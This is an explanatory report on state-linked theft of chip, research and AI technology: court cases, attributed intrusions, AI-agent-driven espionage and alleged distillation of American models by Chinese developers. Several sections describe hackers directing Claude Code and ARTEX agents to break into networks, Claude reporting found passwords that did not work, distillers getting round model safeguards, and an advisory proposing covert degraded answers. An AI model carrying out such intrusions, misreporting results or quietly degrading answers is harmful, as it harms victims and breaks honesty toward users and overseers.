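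The files described how to set up microchip production lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). The former ASML employee shared them through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024. The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's summary of the judgment. It also acquitted him of taking money for the information, as the Associated Press (2025) reported, and gave him a shorter sentence as a result.

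Accounts of the case differ on who received the files. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025) reported that the technology went to Russian intelligence. Duane Morris and Reuters mention only a person or contact in Russia. The offence covers help given to a person in Russia or for use there, so the judges could convict Aksenov without deciding whether his contact was a spy.

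That spared the prosecutors the problem of intent that undid the espionage verdict against Ding, because where the files went mattered more than whom Aksenov hoped to please. When it explained the sentence, however, the court did say that sharing technology with Russia could strengthen its military, with consequences for Ukraine. The Dutch prosecutors could have used export control law instead, and a commentator told WorldECR (2025) that they probably chose sanctions for technical reasons.

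Aksenov's files dealt with factories rather than chip designs, and factories are perhaps harder for Russia to get under sanctions. The files could eventually help Russia make processors, including some for AI, but it would still need the machines to make them. The court did not find that any Russian plant had used the files.

### What Iran and Russia seem to want

The Iranian cases mostly suggest that Iran is trying to get things other countries can buy. Sanctions make it hard for an Iranian university to pay a Western publisher, and they bar American companies from selling Iran a wide range of equipment. Iran has obtained papers through Mabna's websites and equipment through smugglers. In July 2026 a jury found a Massachusetts man guilty of conspiring to export electronic components to Iran, according to ABC News' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026). A few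 weeks earlier, prosecutors had accused the head of an Iranian technology company of shipping more than 250 metric tons of networking equipment made by Cisco, Juniper and others to Iran. The customers allegedly included Iran's nuclear and military programmes and its banks, according to Law360's *Feds Nab Calif. CEO For Allegedly Smuggling Tech To Iran*.

The Russian cases have more to do with the war in Ukraine. Aksenov began sharing files less than a year after the full-scale invasion. The US Department of Justice has also charged members of a network that allegedly bought American technology for Russia's military and intelligence agencies while hiding its real users. It also charged two men over hacking for the FSB, and alleges that they targeted current and former staff of US intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, the State Department and defence contractors. The same hackers also targeted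 journalists and think-tank researchers, and material from one British think tank reached the press before the 2019 election.

The contrast between Iran and Russia is far from clear-cut. Russia also evades sanctions, and the phone-processor secrets are more like Aksenov's files than Mabna's journals. There are so few cases that one new indictment could change the pattern for either country.

### The missing Russian AI cases

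Prosecutors in these Russian cases did not charge anyone with stealing AI models, training methods or designs for AI chips. The case closest to advanced research is the 2023 indictment of a Greek businessman, Nikolaos Bogonikolos, which involved research equipment rather than research data. According to SC Media, prosecutors accused him of smuggling American technology to Russian intelligence agencies and to nuclear and quantum research facilities, for uses that included secure communications.

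Russia may have less use for stolen AI research than China does. It has no developer near the frontier and few advanced chips, and it can download good Chinese models for free. Putin's 2017 remark about leadership in AI suggests that he wants the technology, but Russia has few laboratories that could apply a stolen training method.

The war in Ukraine is a simpler explanation. An intelligence service with limited staff will probably look first for what its army needs this year, such as components, information about Western weapons and the people who supply Ukraine. Most of the cases, including the one against D'iu, fit this explanation. If the war is the main reason, Russian interest in AI laboratories should increase once it ends, or sooner if AI starts to determine who wins battles.

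Russian theft of AI research may also be going undetected. Russia's use of proxies makes this only somewhat more plausible, because a proxy hides who ordered a theft, but the victim can still notice it. Successful use of proxies should therefore result in known but unsolved thefts. Skilled hackers, however, may leave no trace, and some Russian break-ins are public only because security companies described them in technical reports. Police learned of D'iu because a frightened driver called them, and they would have had much less to go on if someone had quietly copied files from the same company.

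The war best explains the known cases, but those cases are weak evidence about the unknown ones. American investigators have spent years looking for Chinese theft in particular, which may be partly why they find more of it.

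## Investigations of break-ins at laboratories, universities and companies

Most break-ins at research institutions never lead to an indictment. The public learns about them mainly from security companies, which investigate for paying customers and publish some of their findings, and occasionally from governments. These investigators don't have to prove their claims to a jury, but they can report on hackers who will never be tried, and they often publish more technical detail than prosecutors do.

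### How investigators decide who did it

The best evidence linking a break-in to earlier ones is usually the servers and accounts the intruders used, and any software they wrote themselves. If the same privately built program turns up in two networks, the intruders were probably the same people, or at least bought from the same supplier. A program that anyone can download is much weaker evidence of a link.

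Private contractors do some of the Chinese state's hacking. The FBI, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and the CNMF (a US military cyber unit) warned about one such group in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). QTFY works for a private company in Nanjing, according to an FBI affidavit cited in Uren's *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company's customers included both the MSS and the PLA. So an investigator who finds QTFY's tools in a network has good reason to suspect the Chinese state, but can't tell from the tools alone which service ordered the attack. QTFY's targets included NASA, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Lumen, a telecoms company that worked with the FBI on the case, said the hackers were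 especially interested in academia.

Working patterns are weaker clues. In November 2026 the security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers had left Chinese comments in their scripts, used a Chinese online service and mostly restarted their servers during business hours. Kaspersky concluded that they probably spoke Chinese, but did not connect them to any known group. Hackers can also fake such clues. According to a 2020 US indictment, Russian military hackers made the malware they used against the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean.

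The choice of victims can suggest who wanted the information. In 2025 the Chinese group APT41 impersonated a US lawmaker in emails to officials, think tanks and academics who worked on trade with China. SecurityBrief US reported that the security company Proofpoint called such changes of target "suggestive of evolving tasking requirements", but acknowledged that the exact reasons are often unclear.

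Governments can also draw on intercepted messages and human sources. According to Dutch press reports in 2018, Dutch intelligence officers had broken into the network of a Russian group, APT29, and used a security camera to watch its members come and go. Such evidence can identify people rather than just computers, but outsiders rarely get to see it. Outsiders also can't easily check Beijing's accusations, such as the claim by Chinese authorities in April 2025 that the NSA had attacked Huawei and defence research institutions in Heilongjiang province (Fortune, 2025).

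Most investigators describe their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high. High confidence normally means that several kinds of evidence agree and no other explanation fits well, though the judgement may still be wrong. Investigators may also have high confidence in only part of a claim, for example that two attacks are linked but not that a government was involved.

Security companies give the same hacking group different names because each company sees a different set of attacks and sorts them in its own way. CrowdStrike, an American company, calls Chinese groups pandas, Russian groups bears and Iranian groups kittens. Proofpoint uses TA, for "threat actor", and a number. Google calls a group UNC, for "uncategorised", until it knows enough to classify it. *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics* (Paganini, 2025) lists 16 other names for APT41, including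 Wicked Panda and TA415. Counting names across several companies' reports would therefore count the same hackers many times.

### Two years inside a medical university

In June 2026 Google described a group it calls UNC6508, which had been spying on medical researchers in North America. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) lists hospitals, universities, military health institutions, professional bodies and regulators among the group's targets. Google found the group's malware at multiple organisations in the United States and Canada, but gave a full account of only one break-in, at a medical research university.

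In September 2023 the hackers broke into a university server running REDCap, software that medical researchers use to build databases and surveys. Google could not confirm how they got in, but saw them checking several organisations' servers for old versions of REDCap that administrators had never removed. Three months later they installed a program that recorded the username and password of anyone who logged in. The program also added itself to each new version of REDCap, so updating the software did not remove it.

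More than a year after the first break-in, the hackers used the collected passwords to get into an administrator's account, because the same login details worked on both systems. This access let them set up an email rule, a feature organisations ordinarily use to monitor messages. The rule secretly copied any email containing certain words or addresses to a Gmail account the hackers controlled.

Google saw activity at the university until November 2025, 26 months after the break-in. It said only that the break-in went undetected for more than a year, while *A hidden hand in the research lab*, by UT Austin's research security office (RSOC), puts the time at over 14 months.

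The rule's search terms are the best evidence of what the hackers wanted. Whitsell and colleagues list AI, uncrewed vehicles, offensive hacking programmes, US military operations in the Indo-Pacific and medical research among the topics. Several terms were misspelled, and the hackers had named the rule "Patroit", so somebody probably typed the list by hand.

Google confirmed that the hackers took login details and emails that matched the terms. It did not say how many emails they took or what was in them, so there is no public confirmation that they obtained any AI research. Whitsell told Cybersecurity Dive that the group was "attempting to gather" information on these subjects. Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, which are unusual subjects for emails at a medical university. Google suspects that the group has other victims outside medicine. If the hackers wrote the list for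 them, it may have matched few of the university's emails.

Google has high confidence that UNC6508 was responsible, because of overlaps in the servers, the repeated use of the same custom malware and the choice of victims. It published less evidence for the link to China. It calls the group "PRC-nexus" and thinks its interests closely match those of the Chinese state, but it doesn't name an agency or a contractor. One of the search terms was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025. That would fit a Chinese customer, although the virus also caused a large epidemic on the French island of Réunion that year. The hackers made attribution harder by using only American internet addresses to reach the administrator's account and the Gmail account.

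### Emails to AI policy experts

Another group was more openly interested in AI, but it approached people who write about policy rather than those who build models. In July 2026, hackers whom Proofpoint calls TA419 posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited American experts to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributed the campaign to a "China-aligned" group.

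The first emails contained no link. If the target replied, the hackers sent a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page, which could capture both the password and the logged-in session. That would let the hackers into the account even if the target had used a second security check, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026).

In February the same group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon was threatening Anthropic that month over its limits on military use, so an analyst might easily have believed the request was genuine.

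Proofpoint did not identify any victims, directly link the hackers to the Chinese government or say whether they got into any accounts. TA419 has also targeted defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025, so AI may just be the newest part of a broader interest in foreign policy. The experts' mailboxes could contain draft advice on export controls and the names of the officials who asked for it. This would help a government prepare for negotiations but be of little use for training a model.

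### CrowdStrike's 58%

On 9 June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that groups linked to China were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies from April 2025 to March 2026. The figure excludes Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike said the group's many operations would have skewed the data.

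Excluding Famous Chollima makes a big difference because the group alone accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations, in which a person controls the attack directly, against the sector. If CrowdStrike counted the same kind of attack for both figures, including the group changes the shares as follows.

| Groups linked to | Published share | Share including Famous Chollima |
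| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 58.5% | about 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | about 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | about 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | about 3% |

The two figures may not be comparable. CrowdStrike calls the 58% "targeted intrusions" in its announcement and "interactive intrusions", another term for hands-on attacks, in a podcast description. Famous Chollima could also reasonably be left out of a comparison of spies, since its main aim is to earn money for the North Korean government.

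The published shares may come from a small number of cases. They exactly match 24, 9, 6 and 2 break-ins out of 41, although any multiple of those numbers would also fit. If the total was 41, Russia's share would be two break-ins.

CrowdStrike's definition of a technology company includes IT service providers and consultants as well as software and chip companies. Hackers often break into such companies to reach their customers. One of the Chinese groups in the count, Sunrise Panda, mostly attacked Asian email systems that might give access to government messages. The 58% is therefore a share of attacks on a large industry, and nobody has published how many of those attacks involved AI research.

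CrowdStrike described China's motive more cautiously in a blog post than in its press release. The blog post called AI capabilities "likely a high-value target" for China. The press release's headline said that China "Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", and the text below it advertised CrowdStrike's security software and a free trial. CrowdStrike sells protection, so it gains from alarming its customers, and it sees the most attacks in places where it has customers. Neither fact makes the count false, but both are good reasons to prefer the blog's wording. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the findings as "vilification and smears", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

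### Russian and Iranian hackers

The best-known Russian campaign against research took place in 2020. That July, British, American and Canadian agencies accused APT29, the group that the Dutch had watched, of attacking organisations developing Covid-19 vaccines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered it at least 95% likely that the group belonged to Russian intelligence, and 80–90% likely that it was after research on the virus or a vaccine. Russia denied the accusation. The agencies did not say what, if anything, the hackers had stolen.

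Later Russian attacks on researchers look more like ordinary political and military spying. In October 2024 Microsoft reported that APT29 had sent malicious emails to thousands of people at more than 100 organisations, including government, defence and academic ones. Microsoft thought the purpose was to collect intelligence, but did not report that the group was looking for AI research. However, The Washington Times (2025) reported that US counterintelligence officials say Russia takes technology from American universities.

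In June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran, the Israeli security company Check Point reported that an Iranian group it connects to the IRGC was contacting Israeli cybersecurity experts and computer science professors by email and WhatsApp. The hackers posed as researchers or as assistants to technology executives, then sent links to fake Google sign-in pages. One message asked a professor for urgent help with an AI system for detecting cyberattacks. The hackers evidently thought AI would interest the professor, but they may not have been after AI research, since a computer scientist in wartime may also have contacts in the armed forces.

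The group overlaps with one that other companies call Charming Kitten, which often poses as journalists or scholars, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Its approaches are much more selective than the bulk copying that prosecutors allege against the Mabna Institute. After the 2026 war with the United States began, CrowdStrike reported that Iranian hackers had moved from espionage towards disruption and destruction, which would leave them less time to look for research.

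### Hacking with AI agents

Spies have begun to hand much of their routine work to AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used the company's Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the work, and Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noted that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

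CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a Chinese group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. The group used ARTEX, a program that coordinates several AI agents, and ran it mostly on DeepSeek's model. A person set the goals and stepped in at important points, while the agents planned and carried out the attacks. According to Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, CrowdStrike had seen hackers enter up to 40 commands an hour by hand, but with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. The targets included 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors.

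It is less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike told Kapko it had confirmed, or believed with moderate confidence, that the hackers entered about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140 organisations. It confirmed further activity inside only nine, Zorz reported. CrowdStrike could study the campaign in detail because the hackers' control server sometimes exposed the agents' transcripts. No government or victim had confirmed the findings by early November, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The operators told the agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's software, a detail that also promotes the company's product.

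The agents mostly used familiar techniques, so the main change is that attacks are faster and cheaper. In the attacks Kaspersky described, the hackers controlled the network's administrator accounts three to four days after installing their agent. UNC6508 took more than a year, though it may have been waiting on purpose. Cheaper attacks may make it worthwhile to target small university laboratories that would not have been worth a skilled hacker's time.

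AI agents could also make attribution harder. ARTEX began as an open-source program, and hackers have used it in at least two other campaigns, so finding it in a network is weak evidence of who broke in. Agents can also work at any hour, so the timing of an attack may reveal less about where the attackers are. For now, the people directing the agents still leave traces. Bot Mutiny notes that Vapor Panda's operators wrote their instructions in Chinese, with timestamps in China Standard Time.

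### OpenAI and the question of stolen weights

The best-known break-in at a leading AI developer has no known connection to a state. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details of its technology from a discussion among employees. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published technical evidence that outsiders could use to check the executives' judgement.

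As of early December 2026, no government, court or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The public cases involve other material, such as Ding's files on data centres and the emails that UNC6508 copied.

This silence is only moderately reassuring. The break-in at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year, and UNC6508's victims didn't know they had anything to report. A company whose model weights were stolen would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government that found out through its own spies might not want to reveal how it knew. Outsiders would also be unlikely to notice a thief who ran the model only on private computers.

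There is some weak evidence against the theft of an American model. Vapor Panda relied mainly on DeepSeek for a campaign against foreign ministries and defence companies, although American models were much better at hacking. A state with a stolen American model might be expected to use it for such work, but it might also withhold it from a contractor careless enough to expose its own transcripts.

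## Claims that Chinese companies copied American models through their outputs

Since February 2026, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of using distillation to get some of the benefit of stealing a model's weights without breaking in. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies collected millions of answers from American models, but much less evidence about how much this improved their own models.

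### How distillation works

In distillation, one model (the teacher) helps to train another (the student). In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner is CSET's interim director and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. In classic distillation, the developer runs both models on the same text and compares their probabilities with a formula called a loss:

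loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the models' vocabulary. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 3%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.76. The lowest possible loss is 0.39, which the student would reach by matching the teacher exactly. It is above zero because the teacher splits its probability among three cities. The developer adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this for a huge number of tokens.

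The student learns from the small probabilities which wrong answers are nearly right. Developers often enlarge them by dividing both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 90%, 7% and 3% become about 68%, 19% and 12%.

A customer of a commercial model usually sees only text. In that case, the developer trains the student to reproduce the text, and the loss for each token is −log q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. In the example, the teacher would probably write Canberra, so the loss would be 0.69 and the student would not learn that Sydney came second. If the developer asked the question thousands of times, Sydney would appear in about 7% of the answers, and the average loss would approach the classic loss. Text alone can therefore teach the student the same thing, but the developer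 needs many more answers.

Developers can also use the teacher model in reinforcement learning, where the student model generates many answers and its developer rewards the good ones. The teacher, a stronger model, can judge which answers are good or write the exercises.

The student can pick up whatever the teacher's answers show, such as how to solve maths problems, write programs or use tools, but it does not receive the teacher's weights, training code or data centres. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't capture a whole model. To copy one outright, a thief would need the file of weights, which she said is several terabytes for the leading models. Safeguards may not carry over, since a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to.

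### OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories, and of using new methods to get past its defences. Google disclosed similar attempts against its own models that month, according to Just Security, a website on national security law.

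Toner considers Anthropic's account the most detailed of the three. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | Anthropic's basis for naming it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; marks for answers; replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | Request data that led to specific researchers |
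| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, servers, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It did not publish the logs or the researchers' names, so outsiders can't check the match between them. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it argued for export controls in the same post.

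Anthropic could see from its logs who asked the questions, but it had to infer what happened to the answers. The inference is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic spotted the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company testing a competitor's product might also switch quickly, but it probably wouldn't need 13 million exchanges.

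Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach without copying anything. Anthropic therefore relied on the many similar requests it saw across accounts for the same few skills. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Toner says developers train frontier models on several trillion words. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 16 billion would be 0.16% of the training data.

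Such a small share can still matter because developers use it at a later stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns language and general facts from an enormous amount of text of mixed quality. Developers then teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools, with far fewer but better examples. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by training a fairly small open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American maths competition, compared with 47% for the same starting model after reinforcement learning alone.

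MiniMax allegedly took about 16 times that number of examples from Claude, and DeepSeek less than a fifth of that number. MiniMax's total was certainly large enough to be useful. DeepSeek's looks more like a supplement to its training than the basis of it, unless the company took much more from other American companies, as OpenAI's memo suggests it may have.

### From the April memorandum to the September advisory

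The White House made the accusation too on 23 April. In a memorandum to the heads of government agencies, Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, run mainly from China. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times), but complained that they seem to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

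Anthropic made the next accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. According to a report carried by Euronext, the company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the total is far higher than that of the three February campaigns combined. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

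On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released six days earlier. He said the company had built an internal platform for the purpose. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* reported that he did not explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment.

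Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot released K3. That is far too little time to design and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size Moonshot gives for K3, but it may be enough for a final round of training on another model's answers. If Moonshot did copy Fable, the copying probably improved a model that was already mostly finished.

The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, published the most detailed official account in a joint advisory on 8 September. They accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese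 AI firms*.

| Company | American models it allegedly questioned | Alleged purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, from late 2024 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT and Gemini, from mid-2025 | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Customer service and agent tasks in Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Training M2 |
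| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 and early 2026 | Coding and agent tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, by mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy (Johnson, 2026, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). They also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, because it left out the cost of data the company had allegedly taken.

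The dates weaken that criticism. Most of the American models that SecureWorld lists in the DeepSeek case, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the original V3, whose cost the agencies were disputing. Only some of the GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have been used for it. DeepSeek's figure is still a poor guide to the full cost of V3, since the company said from the start that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

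The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory, and The Next Web stressed that awareness is not direction. Johnson goes slightly further, describing a practice that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage but don't direct. Both accusations are weaker than those against Xu Yanjun or the Mabna Institute, whom prosecutors described as working for the state.

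### Breach of contract or theft

American officials accept that distillation is common and often harmless. Toner points out that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes a post in which Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" and objected only to the large-scale, covert kind. Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as partly about where standard industry practice begins.

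The clearest wrong is breach of contract. The American companies' terms forbid customers to use answers to train competing models, and Toner describes the alleged conduct as a contractual violation. It is harder to call the conduct theft of trade secrets, because a trade secret has to be secret and the companies sell these answers to any customer. Toner thinks distillation might count as such theft if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data. Reasoning that a developer deliberately hides from customers might also qualify as a trade secret. Copyright offers little protection, because American law covers only works with a human author. None of these accusations came with criminal charges, so no court has had to decide these questions.

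The American companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say that developers trained models on their work without permission or payment. A company that defends its right to learn from other people's books will find it hard to present learning from its own model's answers as a simple case of property theft. The two situations do differ, because customers agree to a contract before using Claude, while the authors never agreed to anything.

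China has both denied the accusations and defended the practice. Its embassy in Washington called the April charge "pure slander", according to a headline in PC Gamer. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the claims about Moonshot lacked evidence or legal basis. The spokesperson pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

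The ministry named no American company that had done this, so its counter-accusation has the same weakness it complained of. The comparison is also imperfect, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation. The short interval between releases is a better argument because it makes it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, though it doesn't rule out late copying.

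### How much the copying helped

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when it told reviewers of its R1 paper for the journal Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data might have contained text written by other AI models. One reviewer said that he couldn't be certain, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested DeepSeek's method could work without such copying. These statements concerned only R1, not the campaigns that allegedly took place later.

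Chinese researchers have published work on distilling Western models, including for military use, according to a Jamestown Foundation review of dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. These papers are evidence of the practice that doesn't depend on the word of an American company or agency, but they don't show how much distillation contributed to Kimi or Qwen.

Several outside experts doubt that these companies succeeded mainly through distillation. Toner told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and that it would be a mistake to treat their progress as theft alone. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and money. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions on the Chinese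 laboratories but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them. This concession carries some weight because a stronger claim would help the case for sanctions.

Toner and Just Security wrote before the September advisory, and the agencies may have secret evidence that would change their conclusions. But the totals the agencies published, billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, are of the same order of magnitude as those Anthropic published in February. Large totals show that the companies found the answers worth paying for. To show that the answers were the core of a model, someone would have to train the model with and without them and compare the results. The accused companies are in the best position to do this.

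American defences against distillation may have delayed a Chinese model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Business Times, reports that in November Z.AI missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. If so, Z.AI relied on the outputs of American models enough that losing them disrupted its plans.

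The evidence is thin because it comes from one anonymous source and covers one model. Large models are also often late for other reasons. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size because of a new design. The same article says Moonshot fears its releases could slow from every six months to every twelve or more, but attributes that to the possible loss of overseas computing power.

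### Responses in Washington and at the companies

In the April memorandum, the government committed to share information with AI companies, help them develop defences, and consider ways to punish those responsible. A day later the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Two House committees opened an investigation that month.

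Congress has considered a more forceful approach, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which a member of the House introduced on 15 April and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a week later. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and Just Security said Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

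Existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. DeepSeek came close to a listing on other grounds. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. China's Commerce Ministry has promised countermeasures if Washington punishes Chinese companies over distillation.

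Sanctions would also affect American businesses that have built products on open Chinese models. Nearly 200 US start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access, according to the Commerce Ministry. Just Security acknowledges that asset freezes would raise hard questions for such companies, and that a listing would require American cloud providers to screen their customers more carefully.

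A new American rule on computing power goes further than any measure aimed directly at distillation. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule may slow the companies accused of distillation, whether or not they copied American models.

For now, stopping distillation is mostly left to the American developers. Anthropic added further safeguards in October to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract, according to Zhou. Developers have been slow to share information about suspected copying with one another, partly because their lawyers worry about antitrust law. Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission clarify what developers may share.

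The September advisory also recommended that developers quietly give worse answers to customers they suspect of distillation. This could spoil a competitor's training data without alerting the competitor. But a company that sends many similar queries for legitimate reasons could also fall under suspicion, and it would have no way of knowing that its answers had got worse.

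## Funding records and joint papers: research shared without a break-in

A company that distils Claude has to get round the terms of sale, but most published research carries no such restriction. An engineer in Beijing can read an American paper on the day it appears, run the code that comes with it and write to the author to propose a joint project. None of this is theft, and it is how science normally works.

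Open collaboration starts to become covert collection when someone hides a fact that would have changed a partner's decision to collaborate, such as who is paying or what the results are for. NCSC gives the example of an American professor who shared genetic data with Chinese researchers. China's Ministry of Public Security later used the data to help build a DNA database for identifying and tracking Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. NCSC does not suggest that anyone stole the data.

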